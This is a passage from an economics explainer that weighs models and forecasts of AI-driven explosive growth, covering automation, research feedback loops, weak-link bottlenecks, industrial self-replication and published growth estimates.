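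B also depends on the price of machine workers. With labour's exponent at two thirds, cutting that price to an eighth makes B four times as large. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used this relationship to ask whether AI could be cheap enough for 30% growth with no further technological progress. They assumed an exponent of 0.7 for labour and started from American figures, a capital stock of $70 trillion and 165 million workers. The condition they found is

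cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. The estimate of the actual cost uses the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performs about 2 × 10^18 a year. Matching a brain would therefore take about $15,000 of hardware, so ordinary saving would be just enough.

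That leaves no margin for error. If an AI worker cost $50,000, people would have to save 46% of output, and at $150,000 they would have to save all of it. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude, and the calculation leaves out robot bodies. It also assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. The cost could also be lower than calculated, because Erdil and Besiroglu hold the price of hardware constant, although it has been falling.

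### Research that machines can do

Growth can accelerate if research keeps raising B. In Davidson's account, this would restore Kremer's loop between population and ideas, which the demographic transition broke. AI systems could take the role that population growth once had in the loop, since higher output would pay for more AI systems.

Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research effort, R, now takes the place of population in Kremer's model, so technology improves according to

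growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−θ),

where c is a constant and θ again measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. The exponent λ is new. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate one another's work. Technology can keep improving at a steady rate only if R^λ grows as fast as A^θ, so in the long run A is proportional to R^(λ/θ).

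The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/θ at about 0.32 for the American economy. Doubling research effort therefore supports a level of technology about 25% higher (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25).

Now let β be the exponent on capital in production, so that Y = A × K^β with human labour fixed. If an economy doubles both its capital and its research effort, output rises by a factor of

2^β × 2^(λ/θ) = 2^(β + λ/θ).

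If output more than doubles, the economy can afford to more than double its capital and research next time, and growth accelerates. The condition for acceleration is therefore

β + λ/θ > 1.

When machines do all the work, β is 1 and output rises 2.5-fold each time capital and research effort double. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that growth would still accelerate with β as low as 0.68, which allows for considerable diminishing returns.

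The table adds this feedback to the automated economy that began with B at one third and a doubling time of 21 years. Research spending rises in line with output, so B increases by about 25% with each doubling.

| Doubling of output | B at the start | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 11.1 |
| Second | 0.42 | 7.2 |
| Third | 0.52 | 5.0 |
| Fourth | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| Fifth | 0.81 | 2.7 |
| Sixth | 1.01 | 2.0 |

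After 30 years, output is about 32 times its starting level, compared with 2.6 times without the feedback. The calculation overstates the speed of growth because it lets technology respond to extra research immediately. But it shows how an economy could reach explosive growth even if full automation did not change its growth rate at first.

Automating research while production still needs people has a much weaker effect. β then stays at about one third, so doubling capital and research effort raises output only 1.57-fold and growth does not explode. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion, but they expect a temporary burst of progress as more computing power goes into research. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The chips' combined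 capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. The burst of research could hasten the invention of machines that automate everything else, in which case the acceleration would last.

The estimate of 0.32 for λ/θ comes from human research, and AI research might be more productive. As more people have become researchers, their average ability has probably fallen. AI developers could avoid this by copying their best system. After adjusting for the fall in ability, the economists Ekerdt and Wu put λ/θ at about 0.6. The ratio also varies between industries. Trammell and Korinek calculate about 5 for semiconductors, where chip efficiency has grown five times as fast as the research workforce, and more than 1 for AI software. They add that chip research may have benefited from ideas in other industries, which would make chip researchers look more productive than they are. Researchers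 may also need information that comes only from real production, which more copies of an AI wouldn't supply.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses similar values, with λ at 0.75 and θ at 2.4, and calculates that a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to rise 600-fold, about one doubling a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort. That would exceed the higher requirement 1,000-fold, but this conclusion depends on the allowance for experiments, which is a guess.

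### Factories that build factories

Y = B × K treats all capital as one substance, which hides the question of how fast factories and machines could actually reproduce. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example. Suppose an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of factories do this while the rest make other goods. Every 100 factories become 175 after two years, so the doubling time is

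2 × ln 2 / ln 1.75 = 2.5 years.

Much of this speed comes from having three quarters of the factories make copies, which is in effect a saving rate of 75%. If only a quarter did, the number of factories would take 6.2 years to double.

Construction times for real projects give the two-year figure some support. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, excluding permit delays. The fastest example is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took ten months by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count.

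They also estimate how soon a robot would earn back its price. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000. One that replaced an employee on $50,000 a year could work about five times as many hours, so its work would be worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for electricity, maintenance and other costs, it would pay for itself in under six months. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes a mass-produced robot at $30,000 and a wage of $30 an hour, which gives a payback time of about six weeks.

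Both estimates value the robot's work at present wages. This is reasonable for the first robots, but millions of them competing for the same jobs would push wages down and lengthen the payback time. The estimates also assume a robot as capable as the worker it replaces, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replaces the imaginary factory with data on American industry. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steelmakers, for example, buy ore, coal and electricity. Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, combines tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each one uses and how fast it wears out. These figures determine the fastest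 rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything and robots did the work for free.

Binder then adds obstacles one at a time. In the table, each row includes the obstacles above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time, plants used as they are now | Doubling time, plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
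| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Consumption matters most, because it roughly halves the growth rate. With plants used as they are now, the final doubling time is slightly longer than Davidson's threshold of 2.6 years. The cost of robots and computing also matters. According to Binder's shorter article, a tenfold increase in that cost has no significant effect on growth, but in the technical series it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years when plants are used as they are now.

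These rates are far above the 3.3% in the earlier example, partly because the fastest-growing economy would produce a very different mix of goods. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Such an economy would use its capital mainly to produce more capital, whereas much of today's capital consists of houses, shops and offices.

Binder measures physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful. A yearly doubling in this model is therefore not a forecast that gross world product would double every year.

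### Getting from today's economy to an automated one

An automated sector would start very small. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the existing economy invests a fraction of its output in an automated sector, which also reinvests everything it produces. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy.

Suppose the old economy invests 5% of its output in the new sector each year. Suppose also that the new sector would double every 1.2 years on its own and needs $1.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output. The new sector's output then matches the old economy's after about five years. If the old economy invests only 1%, this takes about seven and a half years. Investing one-fifth as much thus delays the economy's first doubling by less than three years, because the new sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

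In Binder's more detailed simulation, total production also takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

All of this assumes current production methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets firms adapt, for instance by constructing cheaper, less durable buildings or choosing methods that use more labour now that labour is cheap. This lowers the central estimate for the doubling time to between four and eight months.

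One reader of the first part doubted that manufacturers could double their output of advanced chips every year, because the industry is so complex. Binder, who had not studied the industry in detail, replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that building more capacity can make up for long lead times. Another reader asked who would want all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Other commenters suggested that states or companies might keep building to gain a military or economic advantage over rivals. That is a possible motive, but the input-output tables only show how fast production could grow if its owners chose to reinvest, not whether they would.

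### Is 30% growth believable?

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and considers stagnation plausible too. Besides citing the two feedback loops, Davidson argues that economists don't fully understand why growth has risen so much over history, so 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries isn't enough to rule out another rise.

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed the report and considered 30% growth very unlikely. He objected to the argument that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could rise tenfold again. Like Cotra's factor of ten, that multiple depends on the starting rate, and it would be infinite if early growth was zero. History shows more reliably that growth can rise by about three percentage points, and it includes nothing like a rise of nearly thirty.

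Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive and relied on it less afterwards, but replied that a sceptic in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. Historical ratios are therefore a reason to keep an open mind, but little more.

Jones also asked what 30% annual growth would involve, since over 25 years it would make people about 700 times as rich. Americans today are only about 100 times as rich as someone on the edge of starvation. Davidson answered that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, about 100 times the world average. Raising everyone to that level in 18 years would take 30% annual growth but no new products. This makes such growth easier to picture, though some of what the rich buy, such as a house in the best location, is scarce by nature.

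Jones's most important objection is to the assumption that more capital always produces proportionally more output. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but putting more of them on the road wouldn't get anyone to work faster, and could cause traffic jams. Better transport would require a new invention. If many services are like this, B falls as capital accumulates even when machines do all the work, and growth depends on the ideas loop. Davidson replied that other services, such as medical advice, teaching and therapy, could expand and improve a great deal without new infrastructure. Jones also expected tasks that are hard to automate to hold back growth.

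Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine counterarguments two years later and found none of them decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report that Davidson's estimate was 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. They take regulation seriously as an obstacle, and they warn against confidence in their own estimate because they are applying economic models far outside the conditions in which those models have been tested.

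Their paper adds another route to fast growth. If AI takes over many tasks within a few years, output could jump to a much higher level. Growth would be explosive during the jump, even if it slowed afterwards.

### GATE: growth before full automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this transition. In the model, investment in chips and AI research increases the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each one. The resulting output pays for more investment.

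Several of the model's assumptions slow the process down. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that still need people hold back the rest. Expanding the stock of capital or chips quickly costs extra. The model also leaves out general technological progress, partly because including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, which the model's method can't handle. Another assumption, that a single planner who knows how automation will unfold chooses how much to invest for the good of everyone, speeds the process up.

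Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

The model's default settings, which imply an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, help explain why partial automation has such a large effect. If digital workers become so plentiful that the automated 30% of tasks no longer limit output, and everyone who did those tasks moves to the remaining 70%, the economy's effective supply of labour rises about 2.5-fold. Over five years, that is growth of 20% a year. If the displaced workers don't find other work, effective labour rises only 1.7-fold, or about 12% a year.

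Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with three conservative assumptions added: displaced workers could not change tasks, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive at around full automation.

GATE's default version forecasts world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little. An equally good explanation, which they accept is possible, is that the model omits something investors can see, such as the difficulty of automating physical work. GATE treats physical and mental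 tasks alike, so it includes no separate delay for building capable robots. It is better suited to comparing the effects of different assumptions than to predicting dates.

### Data as a by-product of production

*GATE* makes computing power the main source of AI progress and leaves out training data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) does the reverse. In its model, people and machines generate data whenever they perform a task, and the data make machines better at that task. A fleet of delivery vehicles, for instance, records trips that help train later fleets. Data never wear out, and data from one task may also help with similar ones.

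They first hold the amounts of capital and labour fixed. When tasks are poor enough substitutes, machines eventually take over all of them. An essential task has to be performed even when there is little data on it, and performing it generates the missing data. This result is surprising because bottlenecks usually count against full automation. When tasks are easier to substitute for one another, production can concentrate on those that already have plenty of data, and the others may never be automated.

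Even where automation is eventually complete, the last part is slow, because the share of tasks that people perform falls as a power of time. For example, if the share fell in proportion to 1/t and was 10% in year 10, it would take ten years to halve to 5%, another 20 to halve again, and 40 more to halve a third time.

If people can also invest output in more capital, however, the model's output becomes infinite within a finite time, even if tasks are strongly complementary, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. Accumulated data make machines better at the tasks they already do and let them take on new ones, so in effect B keeps rising without anyone paying for research. As with Roodman's curve, infinite output means that the equations stop applying before that date. The model also assumes that enough data would eventually allow machines to do any task.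 Wages rise at first but then stagnate, because the workers' own output supplies the data used to train the machines that replace them.

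## What could keep doubling times long

Most models that produce explosive growth let machines eventually take over nearly every task. If some necessary tasks continue to need people, those tasks, which economists call weak links, can hold back total output however productive machines become at everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. The accident helped inspire the "O-ring" theory of economic development by Kremer, who also devised the model of population and ideas.

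Land, energy and construction time could also limit growth, even in an economy that no longer needs workers.

### What a free task is worth

Suppose production requires many equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so that more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the outputs of the separate tasks:

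Y = 1 / (average of 1/Yᵢ),

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. Let every task start at 1, so that Y is also 1. Machines then make a share s of the tasks free and unlimited, while the output of the others stays the same. For the free tasks, 1/Yᵢ falls to zero. For the rest it remains 1, so the average is 1 − s and

Y = 1 / (1 − s).

Average speed on a journey works the same way. A traveller who crossed nine tenths of the route instantly but walked the rest would take a tenth of the time needed to walk the whole route.

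| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output (start = 1) | Doublings | Growth per year over 15 years | Same, with an elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 | 16.6% | 6.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 6.6 | 36% | 14% |

These gains happen only once. After 15 years, growth from this source stops unless machines take over more tasks or the remaining ones improve.

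*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, applies the general version of the formula, in which 1/(1 − s) is raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) and σ is the elasticity. It measures s as the share of output that the economy currently pays for the tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third, and making all of it free would raise output by less than a fifth at the paper's preferred σ of 0.3.

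Their evidence for a low elasticity includes the share of income that goes to computers. A chip now carries about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should spend a growing share of their income on it. Instead, computers' share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

The table holds output of the remaining tasks fixed, which is too pessimistic if workers and equipment can move. Suppose half the tasks become free, and the workers and equipment used for them move to the other half and are equally productive there. Output of each remaining task doubles, so total output rises fourfold instead of twofold, or 9.7% a year over 15 years. With 90% of tasks free, total output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. In practice, some workers and equipment would be of little use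 elsewhere. A redundant programmer, for example, can't immediately work as an electrician.

### What past automation implies

To estimate how quickly weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti listed tasks that were essential in 1950 and still are. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool estimate how automated each task was in each decade. For American private business as a whole, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

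Firms automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch brings no gain at first, but gains follow because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If firms had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost.

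These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the estimated advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

They then simulate the economy from 2020 onward. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. One version assumes that past trends in private business continue, while the other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

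| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% (doubling in 35 years) | 4.2% (17 years) |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 (28 years) | nearly 10% by 2040 (about 7 years) |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

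Growth accelerates from the start in both versions, but in the first it accelerates too slowly for most people to notice. The fast version starts at twice the growth rate of the historical trend, so it illustrates a sharp break with the past and does not describe the economy of 2020. Charles Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives newer figures for the fast version, with growth of 13% by 2040.

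Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes even in the version of the model based on private business. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth ends up at the rate people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Output per person would then take 139 years to double, about four times as long as now. In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so slow growth over the next few decades would not show which path the economy was on.

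### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

In the middle case, capital's share of income stays nearly constant and growth in output per person is approximately

0.5% + x / (1 − σ),

where x is the rate at which the number of human tasks shrinks. With σ at 0.3, each 1% reduction in human tasks raises output per person by about 1.4%, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, the number of human tasks halves every 41 years. For growth of 10% a year it would have to halve every 11 years, and for 30% about every four.

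*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) lists several reasons why AI might speed up growth. In the paper's model, each new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but firms would have strong incentives to aim research at the tasks that hold production back. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI. It assumes that research will respond to money and past discoveries as it did before, though AI might help scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments. Coey also suggests adding digital workers whose number grows with investment in AI, since slow growth in human labour is the main drag on the model's economy.

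In replying to the January draft, Coey does not build an alternative model and so gives no growth rate, but does identify the assumption that matters most. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if human tasks initially disappear faster than about 1.75% a year. Their estimate of 1.7% is barely below that, and the error in ChatGPT's answers could easily be larger than the gap.

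However, firms already had an incentive to target bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, and the automation rate stayed near 2% a year. Expecting a much higher rate means assuming that AI differs from earlier machines. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that it does, because what an AI system learns from one task now carries over to others. Data that end between 2017 and 2023 would barely show this change.

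Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Human labour would then no longer be the weak link, so the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering. Jones and Tonetti describe work that seems likely to need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. Most of the disagreement about growth is therefore about how soon robots can do such work, which more growth theory can't resolve.

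### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they think growth of 4% to 5% a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than double-digit growth. They list five assumptions that they say must all hold for AI to produce double-digit growth soon.

First, doubling times could stay long if automation does not spread quickly across the whole economy. A firm that buys a capable AI system may still have to reorganise its work before it gains much. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports a related argument by Imas and co-authors that the timing of this impact may depend on when AI can coordinate work within firms, as well as when it can do individual tasks. The best reply is that growth does not have to depend on existing firms changing. In Binder's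 model, a new automated sector catches up with the old economy within a decade, even if the old economy invests little in it. This reply still requires robots that can build and run factories.

The second assumption is that people keep spending heavily on what machines produce. As in Trammell's example of food and string quartets, spending tends to move away from goods that become plentiful. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the real example of clothing. Nineteenth-century families bought more clothes as prices fell, but by the mid-twentieth century most Americans had full closets and spent the savings on services such as health care and education.

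This shift can slow total growth a lot. If output of automated goods grows 50% a year and everything else grows 2%, total growth is 26% when automated goods make up half of spending, but only 6.8% when they make up a tenth. People may also prefer being served by a person even when a machine could do the job. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), by the economist Samuel Hammond, points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet cafés in Washington pay baristas about $17 an hour.

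The strongest reply here is that investment can sustain demand. A fast-growing economy spends much of its income on machines, power plants and computers, and demand for these doesn't saturate as demand for clothes does. Korinek adds that much of the growth would come from better and newer goods, not more of the existing ones. But people invest in order to consume eventually, and consumption roughly halves the growth rate in Binder's model. If people mainly want the company and care of other people, growth will slow as they begin to spend what they earned from the boom.

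The third assumption is that somebody buys the output and firms invest to produce it. Hammond warns that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. The same essay contains most of the answer, which is that one person's spending is another's income and that governments and central banks can correct temporary shortfalls in demand. A shortage of buyers would last only if the machines' owners neither spent nor invested their income and governments did not tax or redistribute it.

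So far, firms are investing. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, find that five firms' capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, an increase of nearly 50% a year. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the data-centre boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. The imported equipment still counts towards world output. Furman describes an American economy at full employment with inflation above target, so a lack of buyers is not the present constraint. But the boom also depends on high share prices, and investment could fall quickly if those prices fall.

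The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms sooner, because damage to one link can be enough to cause them. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, if a task with a weight of 5% loses 90% of its output, total output falls by 31%. A successful attack on the payment system could do that kind of damage.

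A single attack, even a terrible one, lowers the level of output without necessarily lowering its later growth. An economy growing 30% a year would recover from a 10% loss in about five months. Attacks would have to permanently destroy more than 4% of output every year to hold growth below 10% when it would otherwise be 15%. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws. Fear of attacks might slow growth more than the attacks themselves, if banks, hospitals and power companies refused to connect AI to their systems.

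The fifth assumption is that AI automates research and technology improves explosively. One obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily. This looks manageable for AI, since the computing power that could run virtual researchers has been growing much faster. Research also has weak links of its own, and these are a more serious obstacle. The economist Luis Garicano told Mounk that AI could invent any number of cancer drugs without greatly speeding up clinical trials and approvals, because extra virtual researchers don't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

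However, double-digit growth does not require the fifth assumption. *GATE* and Binder's calculations both produce very fast growth without general technological progress. Automated research would make such growth more likely and help it last, but cheap enough robots and computers could start it.

This also weakens the argument that short doubling times are unlikely because they depend on five assumptions. The assumptions are not independent. AI that automated the economy quickly would probably automate much of research too, and high expected profits would encourage investment. All five are therefore more likely to hold together than if they were independent, in which case a 70% chance for each would give only a 17% chance for all five. The probability of the first assumption matters most.

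### Two estimates from one formula

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out what each put into it. The formula multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = exposed share of output × share profitable to automate × cost saving × labour's share.

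| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

An economy growing 2% a year doubles in 35 years. Adding Acemoglu's gain shortens that to about 34 years, and adding Aghion and Bunel's shortens it to about 26.

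Progress since 2024 has made two of Acemoglu's inputs outdated. The 27% saving came from experiments with early chat assistants, which helped people write or answer customers. AI agents now complete much longer tasks by themselves, and Charles Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, outperformed every human on the company's two-hour coding exam. The 20% figure for the share of tasks exposed to AI is also too low, because current systems can do so much more than those of 2023.

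Acemoglu's reasoning about hard tasks has held up better. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he expects AI to learn quickly where success is easy to check, but only to imitate average human performance where it isn't, as in hiring or teaching teenagers. Coding is comparatively easy to check, so the exam result is weak evidence of how AI will perform on these harder tasks. The 23% figure for profitable tasks, taken from a study of computer vision, also remains uncertain because it depends on costs and adoption as well as ability.

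Replacing only the two outdated inputs with Aghion and Bunel's gives a gain of 3.0% over ten years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is more than four times Acemoglu's result but still far from a new growth mode. In a 2026 paper, Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues apply a similar formula to three scenarios. In their extreme scenario, productivity rises by 13.4% over six years, or about 2.1 percentage points a year.

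The formula can't produce explosive growth. Even if AI could do every task profitably and at no cost, the first three numbers would all be 100% and the gain would equal labour's share, 53.5%, or 4.4% a year over ten years. The formula is an approximation for modest changes, and it leaves out the extra machines that higher output would pay for and the effect of AI on research. It is a reasonable guide to what AI will do as a tool in today's economy, but it can't be used to test whether AI could replace that economy's limiting input.

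### Delays, slower doublings and ceilings

Most accounts treat adoption lags as only delaying a technology's effects. In the talk, Jones says that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 robot race. He expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if the change takes 30 years instead of five.

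A lag can postpone fast growth or slow it, depending on the kind of gain. If full automation lets an economy double every three years indefinitely, a 30-year lag delays that growth without slowing it. But spreading a one-off gain over more years lowers the growth rate throughout. In the weak-link calculation, making 99% of tasks free raises output a hundredfold. Spread over 15 years, that is growth of 36% a year, but over 50 years it is only 9.6%, with a doubling time of about seven and a half years.

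Organisations may also be unable to absorb change fast enough. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who calculates that a decade of 20% annual growth in income per person would bring about 90 years' worth of progress. Schools, courts and regulators would have to adapt nine times as fast as in the twentieth century, or become weak links that slow growth.

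Construction time makes each doubling longer. The automated economy that invests 25% of its output and produces $1.40 a year per dollar of capital grows 30% a year. If new factories take two extra years to build, each year's new capital comes from investment made when the economy was smaller. Growth falls to 19.5% a year and the doubling time rises from 2.6 years to 3.9. With a four-year delay, growth is 15% and output doubles every five years. Long permit delays could therefore keep growth below Davidson's threshold without bringing it close to 3%.

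Construction has kept up with economic growth of 10% a year before. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. But these countries, like China after 1978, could copy existing methods, so their growth is better evidence that an economy can build quickly than that it can invent quickly.

Land could limit how far output can grow. Trammell and Korinek's optimistic calculation keeps land's share of income at 5% however large the economy becomes, which assumes that other inputs can replace land fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 instead, output can rise at most 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, under the weak-link formula with land as the only scarce input. With an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is only 3.6-fold. Taller buildings and higher crop yields would raise these limits by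 making each hectare more productive, and Ege Erdil told Understanding AI that people don't use most of the Earth's land.

Energy sets a more distant limit. People use less than 1/5,000 of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, which leaves room for about 12 doublings if energy use rises in step with output. Those doublings would take nearly 290 years at 3% growth and about 32 years at 30%. More efficient machines could extend this period, but not forever, because thermodynamics limits efficiency. Energy therefore rules out a century of 30% growth, but not a decade or two. Davidson accepts that bottlenecks will eventually slow growth and claims only that a period of explosive growth could come first.

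## Forecasts and present growth figures

Published forecasts for the next decade imply economic doubling times of anywhere from one year to about 33 years. They are hard to compare because some forecasters describe what AI could do and others describe what they think is most likely. Most of the forecasts also cover the United States or rich countries rather than the whole world.

### The forecasts on one scale

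The highest growth forecasts come from current and former employees of AI companies, three of whom Moll and Imas quote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30% a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

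The economist Tom Cunningham has compiled growth forecasts for 2025 to 2035. Moll and Imas cite his collection as evidence that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders, and they suspect that these insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. That may be true, but people in a fast-growing sector would also be the first to notice if a new growth mode had begun.

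Most economists give much lower figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035. It also cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over ten years in the most exposed countries. The economist Gad Levanon expects American growth to average 3% to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

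The table adds the Penn Wharton and OECD gains to an assumed 2% growth without AI.

| Forecast | Where and when | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton | United States, to 2035 | 2.15% | 33 years |
| OECD | Most exposed countries, over ten years | 2.4% to 3.3% | 29 to 21 years |
| Levanon | United States, to 2031 | 3% to 4% | 23 to 18 years |
| Moll and Imas | Advanced economies, next 10 to 15 years | 4% to 5% | 18 to 14 years |
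| Amodei | What AI could bring, no date given | 10% to 15% | 7.3 to 5.0 years |
| Aschenbrenner | What the decade ahead could bring | 30% and beyond | 2.6 years or less |

Douglas is missing from the table because "economic doublings" doesn't specify a growth rate. Moll and Imas take it to mean 100% a year, but other readings are possible.

| Doublings during the 2030s | Growth per year | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
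|---|---|---|
| One | 7.2% | 2 |
| Two | 14.9% | 4 |
| Three | 23.1% | 8 |
| One every year | 100% | 1,024 |

Douglas's plural implies at least two doublings, which would require average growth of at least 14.9% a year, the top of Amodei's range. If Douglas meant only two, the two Anthropic forecasts agree. On Moll and Imas's reading, output in 2040 would be 256 times as high as with two doublings. Growth would probably not be steady. If it were 5% a year until 2035, two doublings by 2040 would require about 26% a year after that.

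### Anthropic's three scenarios

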